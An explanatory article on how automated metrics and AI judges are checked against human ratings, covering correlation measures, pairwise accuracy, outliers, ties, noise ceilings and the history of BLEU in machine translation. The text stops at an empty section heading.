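# The gap between automated scores and human ratings as a test of benchmark reliability

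## Proxy scores, human ratings and what a gap between them means

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat it as a task and a metric that together stand for a wider ability, which nobody can observe directly. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

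Exact matching works when a task has one right answer, but a translation, summary or picture has many acceptable versions, and which is better is a matter of human judgement. The direct way to score such work is to collect human ratings, which can be scores, error counts, preferences between two outputs, or decisions to accept or reject. Only 13.0% of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used human ratings, and 1.8% used nothing else.

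Evaluators use automated scores in place of human ratings mostly to save time. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a study in which physicians needed about ten minutes to assess one AI-written summary of a patient's records, while an AI model took 22 seconds. At that pace, 1,000 summaries would take one physician about 167 hours and the model about six. Each new version of the system also writes new summaries, which someone has to assess again.

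Researchers therefore use a proxy score, a number that a program produces in place of the human judgement. To test the proxy, they collect human ratings for a sample of the same outputs and compare the two, which is called meta-evaluation. They then have to work out how much they can infer about the benchmark from a gap between the scores and the ratings.

### Four kinds of proxy

The oldest kind of proxy score measures overlap with a reference answer. BLEU, a formula from 2002, counts the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human translation of the same sentence. If the human version is "The meeting was postponed until Friday", the output "They have put the meeting off to Friday" scores badly even though it means the same. "The meeting was not postponed until Friday" shares almost every word with the human version but means the opposite. Oliva, Correia and colleagues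 (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, point out that the developers of such formulas checked them against human ratings on one particular task. They checked BLEU on translation, by comparing whole systems, and ROUGE, a similar formula, on news summaries. Both are now used for many other tasks.

A trained metric is a model that has learned to estimate quality from examples. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Order in the Evaluation Court*, describe one such metric, BLEURT, as fine-tuned, or trained further, on human judgements. Such a metric can give the paraphrase about the postponed meeting a high score even though few words match. It can still score the version with "not" in it too highly. Oliva and colleagues note that metrics which compare numerical representations of meaning may place a sentence and its negation close together.

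Software benchmarks usually use executable tests as the proxy score. A task might be to write a function that sorts a list of dates. A script then runs the function on a few prepared lists and checks the output. The result is pass or fail, so nobody has to judge the wording of an answer. But the tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and a function can pass them all and still be code that an experienced reviewer would send back for changes.

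The newest kind is the automated judge, an AI model that grades the outputs of other models. A user might give it a customer's complaint, a chatbot's reply and a short list of criteria, and ask for a score out of 100. The judge doesn't need a reference answer, and users can ask it to score any quality they can describe. But Oliva and colleagues observe that its scores change with the wording of the instructions, even when the instructions describe the same quality.

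### Repeatable scores can be wrong

Psychologists and educational testers distinguish between a measurement's reliability and its validity. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as the consistency of scores across different occasions, editions of a test or raters. Validity is whether the scores capture the concept the tester had in mind. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to automated judges. It links random error, which scatters repeated measurements, to lower reliability, and systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction, to lower validity. Validity also depends on how a score is used, so a score may be good enough for spotting a broken system but useless for choosing between two strong ones.

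Repeatability alone is cheap. BLEU is a formula, so the same text with the same settings gives the same number every time, including for the sentence that says the opposite of what it should. (The settings do matter, and Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, found that 63.6% of the papers using BLEU in their sample gave no details of the implementation.)

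Automated judges can show the same pattern. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) used 300 answers written by GPT-2, a very small and old language model, to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two small judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored every answer three times under a fixed rubric. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Both also scored the answers higher than people did, by 23 and 9.5 points on average.

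The nine people agreed almost perfectly (the average correlation between pairs was 0.967), so noise in the human ratings is very unlikely to explain the result. The experiment is small, and judges of this size are far weaker than current ones. It shows that a judge's scores can be highly repeatable and still match human opinion poorly, but it doesn't show how common this is.

In everyday talk, "benchmark reliability" usually covers both reliability in the strict sense and validity. Someone who calls a benchmark unreliable often means that its score does not track what they wanted to know, which is a failure of validity. They seldom mean that a second run would give a different score.

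### Level error and ranking error

Tiwari's judges were too generous, which is a level error. A level error occurs when the proxy score is higher or lower than the human score for the same system. A ranking error occurs when the proxy puts two systems, or two outputs, in the opposite order from the human raters. Either error can occur without the other, and which one matters depends on how people use the score. The level must be right if a hospital will accept any system scoring above 80, but only the order matters for a leaderboard.

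For the order, the thing to find out is whether the error is the same for every system. Take three invented systems that human raters score at 80, 75 and 60, and two proxies that both flatter them:

| System | Human score | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 82 |
| B | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 64 |

Proxy P's scores are all ten points too high, but its ranking is correct, and anyone who knows about the error can subtract it. Proxy Q is closer to the human scores, with an average error of a little over five points, but it gives B ten extra points and A only two, which wrongly puts B first. Subtracting one number from every score would not fix that ranking. Perhaps Q gives higher scores to B's writing style. A larger test set would not help, because B would write in the same style on every new question, whereas purely random errors would tend to cancel out.

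Real metrics behave like Q. *Favi-Score* (2024) calls the effect favoritism. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) likens such a metric to a measuring stick that changes length with the object, and examines XCOMET, the best-performing metric in the 2023 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. Experts rated the translations by deducting points for each error according to its severity, so zero is the best possible score. For Chinese to English, they ranked Lan-BridgeMT first of fifteen systems and NLLB-Greedy last. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT's translations and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy's.

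XCOMET scored the best system too low and the worst too high. After von Däniken and colleagues converted its scores to the human scale, its errors ranged from 0.8 points too low to 2.0 points too high. That 2.8-point spread is large given that only about 4.5 points separated the first and last systems. XCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy twelfth, while human raters ranked it fifteenth. It also reversed the top two systems, but this is weaker evidence because their human ratings differed by only 0.2 points.

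A metric can agree well with human ratings at one level and poorly at another. XCOMET did well on the usual test, with a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings at the segment level, where individual translations are compared. That is high for this kind of work. The ranking errors appeared at the system level, where each system has one average score. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) found the opposite pattern in a comparison of 21 metrics, which reflected human judgements of the outputs only weakly but performed reliably at the system level.

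### The inference and its premises

The 2017 paper also briefly states the usual argument from such findings, that using these metrics is sensible only if they correlate well enough with human preferences. By this argument, if a proxy departs from human ratings, the benchmark built on it is untrustworthy. That inference depends on three premises that people seldom state in print.

One assumption is that the human ratings are sound. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that this holds in general, because studies of text generation have long defined their criteria loosely and given raters vague instructions. They also show that the human raters and the automated judge may have been given different tasks. Raters for SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries, judged fluency on a scale of 1 to 5, with several summaries side by side. Later tests of automated judges on SummEval used scales of 1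 to 3 or 1 to 100, showed the summaries singly or in pairs, and in one case confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. In other fields, the raters disagree with each other. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, cite a medical benchmark on which clinicians agreed slightly more with a panel of automated judges than with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

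Using the gap as a test also assumes that it is more than noise. Human ratings come from a limited number of people and outputs, and a second sample would give somewhat different averages. If a proxy reverses the order of two systems that people rated half a point apart, the proxy may be wrong, or the human sample may have put them in the wrong order. Benchmark papers often give readers no way to tell which. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the ones they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

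The inference also assumes that the gap changes a conclusion someone would draw. Proxy P in the table is ten points off, but someone who only wants the best system would still choose correctly. The hospital with a threshold of 80, however, would wrongly accept B on a score of 85, when its own experts would have rated it 75. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* notes that clinicians, developers and hospital governance bodies may consult automated scores when they choose a model.

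Whether the premises hold has to be settled case by case, and that takes proxy scores and human ratings for the same outputs.

### How often researchers check

Researchers often don't collect human ratings, or don't compare them with the automated scores. Schmidtová and colleagues read 110 papers on text generation from two conferences in 2023, of which 102 evaluated a system. Of these 102, 98 used automatic metrics and 53 used both metrics and human evaluation, but only a small minority related the two, even informally. Researchers cited a correlation with human judgement to justify only five of more than 600 uses of a metric.

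Automated judges have spread since then, and the checking has not kept up. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a later version of their survey, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues had AI models extract information from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with open-ended text generation. Automated judges appeared in under 1% of these papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 explicitly compared it with human ratings, or 37.4%. (The survey's headline figure of "fewer than 8%" is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge to check.)

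A further 179 papers used both a judge and human raters but reported no comparison between them. In about three quarters of these papers, the judge and the raters scored at least one criterion in common, so a comparison was possible. Where researchers did compare, judges' scores tracked human ratings moderately well on overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and for coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

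These counts are approximate, since people who re-read 90 of the papers agreed with the AI extraction about whether a comparison was present in 88.9% of cases. A paper with no comparison of its own may also rely on an earlier validation of the same judge. This is reasonable if the task and the systems are similar, but risky if the judge's error depends on the system, as XCOMET's did. After the survey adjusted for year, task and conference, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, so judges have not simply replaced human raters.

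Checks on automated judges are also limited in medicine, where a wrong score could do more harm. Li and colleagues found 49 healthcare studies that used automated judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested the judge for any kind of bias. None examined whether its scores stayed stable over time, so the studies lack long-term evidence even of repeatability, which was high in Tiwari's small judges.

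## How the gap is calculated

Once researchers have proxy scores and human ratings for the same outputs, they need a measure of how well the two agree. There are many, and a metric can do well on one and badly on another. Take five invented systems, which human raters and two automated metrics have each scored from 0 to 100:

| System | Human score | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
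| 2 | 62 | 52 | 62 |
| 3 | 64 | 54 | 64 |
| 4 | 66 | 56 | 68 |
| 5 | 68 | 58 | 66 |

Metric A scores every system ten points lower than the raters did. Metric B gives the three weakest systems the same scores as the raters but swaps the scores of the top two, so it ranks System 4 first, while the raters ranked System 5 first. In the formulas below, N is the number of systems, hᵢ is the human score of system i, mᵢ is its metric score, and Σ means a sum over all systems.

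### Distance between the scores

The mean signed error is the average of metric score minus human score:

mean signed error = Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ) / N

It comes to −10 for Metric A and 0 for Metric B. A signed average detects a general tendency to score too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel. B's two errors, +2 for System 4 and −2 for System 5, disappear from it. The mean absolute error ignores the signs:

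mean absolute error = Σ|mᵢ − hᵢ| / N

This gives 10 for A and 0.8 for B. B is closer to the raters on both measures but ranks the wrong system first, like Proxy Q in the earlier example. This happens because B's errors for the top two systems differ by four points, while the raters' scores for those systems differ by only two.

Both averages also require the metric and the raters to use the same scale, and often they don't, as with XCOMET.

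### Correlation

Correlation coefficients work across different scales. Pearson's r measures how close the points would lie to a straight line if someone plotted the metric scores against the human scores. Let uᵢ be the distance of hᵢ from the average human score, and vᵢ the distance of mᵢ from the average metric score. Then:

r = Σuᵢvᵢ / √(Σuᵢ² × Σvᵢ²)

The average human score is 64, so the values of u are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. B's average is also 64, and its values of v are −4, −2, 0, 4 and 2. The products of u and v add up to 36 and each sum of squares is 40, so r is 36/40, or 0.90. For A, r is exactly 1.

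Adding the same number to every metric score leaves r unchanged, so A's ten-point error doesn't affect it. Pearson's r can also understate how well a metric ranks systems if its scores rise unevenly. A metric that gave the five systems 1, 2, 4, 8 and 100 would rank them perfectly, but its r would be only 0.75.

Spearman's ρ deals with uneven scores by applying Pearson's formula to the ranks. If there are no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between a system's two ranks, the formula simplifies to:

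ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

The uneven metric now gets a perfect 1. B has two systems one rank out of place, so its ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. But because ρ uses only ranks, swapping two neighbouring systems lowers it by the same amount whether the raters put them half a point or twenty points apart.

Kendall's τ compares the systems two at a time. A pair is concordant if the metric and the raters put the two systems in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs:

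τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Five systems form ten pairs. B orders nine of them correctly and one incorrectly, so its τ is 0.80. Like Spearman's ρ, τ detects errors in ranking but not errors in the level of the scores, however large.

### Pairwise accuracy and its soft version

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the right order:

pairwise accuracy = C / (N(N − 1)/2)

B's pairwise accuracy is 9 out of 10. If there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is Kendall's τ on a different scale, since τ equals twice the accuracy minus 1. Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret than τ, because people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems.

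None of these measures shows where in the ranking a mistake occurred. A metric that swapped Systems 1 and 2 instead of 4 and 5 would have the same r, ρ, τ and pairwise accuracy as B, but would rank the best system first. With twenty systems there are 190 pairs, so a metric could reverse the top two and still have a pairwise accuracy above 99%. Checking whether a metric ranks the best system first therefore requires a separate comparison.

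Pairwise accuracy also treats every pair alike, including pairs that the raters could barely tell apart. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, therefore proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confident the metric and the raters are about each pair. They measure confidence with a permutation test. For every source sentence, a program decides at random whether to swap the two systems' scores, and then recalculates the difference between their averages. It does this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead. A value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means that the two are indistinguishable. If pʰ is the value from the human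 ratings and pᵐ the value from the metric, then:

soft pairwise accuracy = the average of 1 − |pʰ − pᵐ| over all pairs

Suppose the human ratings only weakly favour System 5 over System 4, with a p-value of 0.20. If B's p-value is 0.60, which slightly favours System 4, B gets a credit of 0.60 for the pair. If its p-value is 0.98, which strongly favours System 4, it gets 0.22. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it zero in both cases. A metric that ranks the pair correctly can still lose credit for overconfidence. With a p-value of 0.01 in favour of System 5, it would get 0.81.

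Soft pairwise accuracy distinguishes between metrics better than pairwise accuracy does. With five systems, pairwise accuracy can take only eleven values. In the English to German part of WMT's 2022 round, which had 14 systems, pairwise accuracy gave the 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared only 11 different scores, while soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric a different score. Across six datasets, soft pairwise accuracy increased the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by 31% on average.

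*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calls this measure a heuristic, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference and isn't a calibrated probability. With enough sentences, even a difference of a tenth of a point can produce a p-value near 0. Like the correlations, the measure also misses errors that shift every score by the same amount. If Metric A scores every output exactly ten points lower than the raters do, all its p-values match theirs and it gets a perfect 1.

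WMT's organisers have used most of these measures in turn to compare metrics at the system level. According to Thompson and colleagues, they used Spearman's ρ until 2013 and then switched to Pearson's r, partly because ρ so heavily penalised metrics for ranking systems of nearly equal quality in the wrong order. They later dropped Pearson's r, partly because it was sensitive to unusually good or bad systems, and adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021 and soft pairwise accuracy in 2024.

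### One very bad system can hide the errors

Suppose a sixth system joins the comparison, and it is so poor that the raters and both metrics give it 20. B still gets the top two the wrong way round, but its results improve on almost every measure:

| Measure | Metric A, five systems | Metric B, five systems | Metric B, six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 10 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
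| Pearson's r | 1 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's τ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Right winner? | Yes | No | No |

Pearson's r changes most because it multiplies each system's distances from the two averages. System 6 lies almost 37 points below the new average of 56.7, so it contributes about 1,344 of the 1,649 in the numerator. The effect can be much worse than it is for B. A metric that ranked the five good systems backwards, at 68, 66, 64, 62 and 60, would have an r of −1 without System 6 and 0.95 with it. The problem would be visible in its pairwise accuracy, which would be only 5 out of 15 with all six systems.

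Outliers have distorted real comparisons of metrics. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the metrics in WMT's 2019 round, which had 22 systems for English to German, two of them far worse than the rest. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, had a correlation of 0.92 with the human scores. Without the two outliers it fell to −0.01, so YiSi-2's scores separated the very bad systems from the rest but were unrelated to quality among the other twenty. BLEU and ESIM, a trained metric, looked almost equally good with the outliers included, at 0.97 and 0.99, but fell to 0.81 and 0.93 without them.

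An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is on the other systems. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor system, and its correlation with human ratings was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. Such a mistake is evidence against the metric, so Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers; reporting both correlations avoids the problem.

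The rule for identifying outliers uses the median because an extreme score distorts the mean and standard deviation normally used to detect it. The rule takes each human score's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances, and multiplies it by 1.483 to get a unit of distance. Any system more than 2.5 units from the median is an outlier. For the six invented systems, the median score is 63 and the median distance is 3, so the unit is about 4.4 points. System 6 is 43 points from the median, or nearly ten units. By the usual calculation, it would be only a little over two standard deviations below the mean, so the same cut-off of 2.5 would miss it.

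Pairwise measures limit the effect of an outlier but don't remove it. Each pair counts once, however far apart the two systems are. System 6 still added five easy pairs, which raised B's pairwise accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93.

### Why averages can agree when single outputs don't

So far each system has had one score, but that score is usually an average over hundreds or thousands of outputs. A metric can be poor at judging the single outputs and still rank the systems well. To see why, split the metric's score for one output into three parts:

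metric score = human score + bias for that system + random error

Suppose the quality of a system's outputs varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the metric's random error has a standard deviation of 20. At the segment level, the metric's correlation with human scores would be only 10/√(10² + 20²), or about 0.45. Averaging the metric's scores over n outputs reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 20/√n. With 1,000 outputs per system, it is about 0.6 points, and random error alone would put two systems that differ by two points in the wrong order only about once in 80 comparisons.

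Adding sentences doesn't shrink the bias, so a million more would only make B more likely to rank the wrong system first. High agreement with human ratings at the system level but low agreement at the segment level therefore means that the metric's errors mostly cancel out. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, used as an automated judge, was in the top group at the system level but ranked only eighteenth at the segment level. The opposite pattern, which XCOMET showed, occurs when a metric scores single outputs fairly well but favours some systems.

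*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) estimates how much of metrics' error is bias. The study used 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT's 2016 to 2019 rounds and simulated repeated experiments by resampling the data. BERTScore, a metric that compares numerical representations of words, ranked the two systems differently from the raters in 10.2% of pairs. Bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of this, the metric's random variation for 1.3, and noise in the human ratings for 0.3. For BLEU, bias accounted for 12.7 points out of 14.1, so a larger test set would have reduced either metric's error very little.

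Wei and Jia treat average human ratings as unbiased but noisy. They calculate that reliably detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgements, even if the annotator scored every sentence correctly. They estimate that BERTScore chose the better system as often as a human evaluation with 600 judgements per system did. This comparison depends on the raters, many of them crowdworkers, being unbiased.

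### Single outputs often tie

To test a metric at the segment level, WMT's organisers usually compare only translations of the same source sentence, then average over the sentences. If they pooled all the systems' outputs instead, a metric could do well just by giving lower scores to translations of difficult sentences. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) point out in *Ties Matter* that comparing translations of the same sentence produces many ties. In WMT's 2022 English-to-German data, experts gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, mostly because neither contained an error.

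Versions of Kendall's τ treat ties differently, and the choice of version can change which metric ranks higher. One version, which WMT used for several years, counts a tie in the metric's scores as a mistake. That version ranked MaTESe, which often gives tied scores, sixteenth of 18 metrics, while another ranked it second. The more favourable version is also flawed, because it leaves out any sentence for which a metric gives every translation the same score, since the correlation is then undefined. MaTESe's average therefore covered 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X had the higher correlation, at 0.296 against 0.281 for MaTESe.

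Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that also rewards correct ties:

segment-level accuracy = (pairs in the right order + pairs correctly tied) / all pairs

Many metrics produce long decimals and almost never give an exact tie, so they would get pairs wrong whenever raters scored two translations equally. Tie calibration corrects for this by finding a threshold, ε, and treating any two scores less than ε apart as equal. Suppose raters give the five systems' translations of one sentence 50, 70, 70, 70 and 90, and Metric B gives them 55, 72, 73, 71 and 88. Three of the ten pairs are ties for the raters. B has no ties, so it gets only the other seven pairs right. With ε set to 3, the scores 71, 72 and 73 count as tied and B gets all ten right. In practice, a program tries many thresholds on the whole test set and keeps the one with the highest accuracy.

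A high share of ties also makes this accuracy harder to interpret. On the 2022 English to German data, a dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 0.534 and the best real metric scored 0.605, so a value of 0.6 is only a modest improvement over calling every pair a tie. A threshold chosen on one dataset may also not work on another. For the metric BLEURT, the best ε for Chinese to English in 2021 was close to zero and worked poorly on the 2022 data, probably because ties had risen from 23% to 41% of pairs. The threshold can also produce an inconsistent ranking. With an ε of 1.5, a score of 1 ties with 2, and 2 ties with 3, but 1 and 3 don't tie.

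### Yes/no labels

Some human ratings are decisions, such as whether to accept a piece of code. The plain rate of agreement can mislead here, because two people who both accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sides would agree if each assigned its labels at random but kept its own share of yes and no labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

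Suppose a buyer accepts any of the five systems that scores at least 65. Using the raters' scores, the buyer would accept Systems 4 and 5. Using Metric A's, the buyer would accept none, since its highest score is 58. Metric A and the raters therefore agree on three systems out of five, or 0.6. Chance agreement is also 0.6 (0.4 × 0 for yes plus 0.6 × 1 for no), so A's kappa is 0. Metric B leads the buyer to accept the same two systems as the raters' scores do, so its kappa is 1. Metric A has the lower kappa even though it ranks the systems perfectly and B picks the wrong winner, because whether a system passes a fixed threshold depends on the level of its score.

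Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If an automated judge and a reviewer agree on 86 of 100 pieces of code and each accepts 50, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.72. If each accepts 90 instead, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.22. Kappas from datasets with different acceptance rates are therefore hard to compare. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, so it helps to report how many bad outputs the judge accepted and how many good ones it rejected.

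### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.6 with human ratings may mean that the metric is mediocre, or that the ratings are too noisy for any metric to do much better. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, can separate these two explanations. In this theory, the human score is h = t + e, where t is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give and e is random error. Similarly, the metric score is m = s + f. The reliability of the human scores, Rₕ, is the share of their variance that comes from t, and the reliability of the metric scores, Rₘ, is the share of their variance that comes from s.

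If the two errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, so cov(m, h) = cov(s, t). But they do increase the spread of the scores. The standard deviation of h is that of t divided by √Rₕ, and the same holds for m and s with √Rₘ. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, it follows that:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rₕ × Rₘ)

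Under the attenuation formula, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(Rₘ × Rₕ), where Rₘ is the reliability of the metric and Rₕ is the reliability of the human ratings. The noise ceiling is the formula's value when the true correlation is 1. For a perfectly repeatable metric such as BLEU, Rₘ is 1 and the ceiling is √Rₕ. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, and a repeatable metric with an observed correlation of 0.60 would have a true correlation of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. For an automated judge whose scores vary between runs, with a reliability of 0.81, the ceiling would drop to √(0.64 × 0.81), or 0.72.

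Averaging ratings from more raters raises the ceiling because the average is more reliable than a single rating. If one rating has reliability R, the average of n ratings has reliability nR / (1 + (n − 1)R), by the Spearman–Brown formula. If R is 0.30, the ceiling is 0.55 for one rater, 0.75 for three and 0.90 for ten. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a test of automated judges for qualitative research, reports reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55 for single human ratings, which would put the ceiling for one rater at 0.70 to 0.74.

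*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies the correction to a model that estimates how safe streets look to people. The model's correlation with human ratings was 0.262 and the ceiling was 0.737, which gives a corrected correlation of about 0.36. Noise in the ratings explains part of the shortfall, but most of it comes from the model. In Tiwari's experiment, the raters agreed closely enough to put the ceiling above 0.99, so noise explains almost none of the two judges' shortfall.

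The ceiling is the correlation a perfect metric would reach, and a typical human rater would usually fall well below it. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters judged the fluency of language learners. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.979, so the ceiling was 0.99. The expected correlation between a single rater and that average was about 0.60. A metric that had a correlation of 0.70 with the average would do better than a typical rater but still be far below the ceiling.

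Pairwise accuracy has a ceiling too. In Wei and Jia's translation data, even a metric that put every pair in the true order would disagree with the raters' order in about 5% of pairs, because the raters' averages are sometimes wrong.

The correction accounts only for random error. If all the raters prefer long answers, for example, that preference counts as part of the true score. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives an example from SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. One automated judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each group's average was reliable, so correcting for noise would explain little of this difference. The two groups seem to have been rating different things.

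### Confidence intervals when there are few systems

Agreement at the system level often depends on a handful of systems, which makes it very uncertain. An approximate confidence interval for Pearson's r uses Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(N − 3)

For Metric B, r is 0.90 and z is 1.47. With five systems, the standard error is 0.71, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.09 to 2.86. Converting back to r gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with both a nearly perfect metric and a nearly useless one. If B had the same correlation across twenty systems, the interval for r would be 0.76 to 0.96.

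The formula assumes roughly normal scores, and an outlier breaks that assumption. With System 6 included, the interval for B runs from 0.98 to above 0.99. This makes the comparison look much more precise, but the only new information is that B separates a terrible system from the others.

Pairwise accuracy has the same problem, though less obviously. Five systems give ten pairs, but the pairs aren't independent tests because each system appears in four of them. If the metric misjudges one system, it can get all four of that system's pairs wrong. Chance results are also common in small comparisons. For example, a metric that ranked four systems at random would get the whole order right one time in 24.

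Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for four systems at a time and found that the results were unstable. For German to English, BLEU's scores correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth. For the top four, a group that differs by only one system, the correlation was −1, the worst possible result. Earlier analysts had read low correlations among the best systems as a sign that metrics fail on good translations, but Mathur and colleagues found similar swings in groups of weaker systems and concluded that there was too little data to tell.

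A confidence interval is only informative if it reflects the right source of uncertainty. Researchers often resample the test sentences while keeping the systems fixed, which shows whether the result would hold for the same systems on new sentences. Adding sentences narrows this interval. To learn how the metric would perform on new systems, researchers have to resample the systems as well, and then only adding systems will narrow the interval much.

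A confidence interval calculated only from a metric's scores doesn't account for the metric's bias. Gao and colleagues tested this with GEMBA, which uses a language model to score translations. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two translation systems from GEMBA's scores alone, using hundreds of sentences. The intervals were very narrow, but they contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time.

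## Machine translation: BLEU in 2005 and a metric-trained system in 2025

Machine translation researchers regularly collect automated scores and human ratings for the same systems, so the gap between them has been documented for two decades. In 2005, BLEU gave sixth place to the entry that people liked best. In 2025, a combination of much more advanced metrics ranked one system first almost everywhere, but human raters disagreed with that ranking.

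### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU takes every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the machine's translation and calculates what share of them also occur in the human reference. A word counts only as often as the reference contains it, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". The formula then combines the four shares and lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the reference, since a system could otherwise do well by translating only the easy words. If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the reference:

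BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is 1 if the translation is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, but this example uses a single sentence. Suppose the reference is "the minister said on Monday that talks will resume in Geneva", and a system writes "on Monday the minister said talks will resume in Geneva". All ten of its words occur in the reference, as do seven of its nine two-word sequences, four of its eight three-word sequences and two of its seven four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four shares is 0.58. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so B is 0.90 and the BLEU score is 0.52.

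This output consists of three pieces of the reference in a different order, and their order barely affects BLEU. "The minister said talks will resume in Geneva on Monday" uses the same three pieces and also scores 0.52, but it means that the talks will resume on Monday, whereas in the reference the minister spoke on Monday.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed that a translation can be split between the word sequences that match the reference, and the pieces reordered, without lowering its BLEU score. Ten pieces can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways. A system can also replace any word that isn't in the reference with another such word without lowering the score. People would find most of these variants much worse than the original, or nonsensical. The paper concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary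 nor sufficient for a better translation.

The 2006 paper's main practical example was the 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, of systems that translated Arabic into English. Human raters ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had edited the program's output for that entry, which made the text better for readers without bringing it much closer to the wording of the reference translations. BLEU's error therefore depended on the kind of system. The paper still recommended BLEU for tracking small changes to one system, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

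As translation systems improved, overlap formulas became less useful for telling them apart. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers turned to trained metrics, such as MetricX and the COMET family, which includes XCOMET. Some of these, such as CometKiwi, need no reference translation and compare the output directly with the source text. By 2025, several developers had also used such metrics to train translation systems.

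### How AutoRank worked

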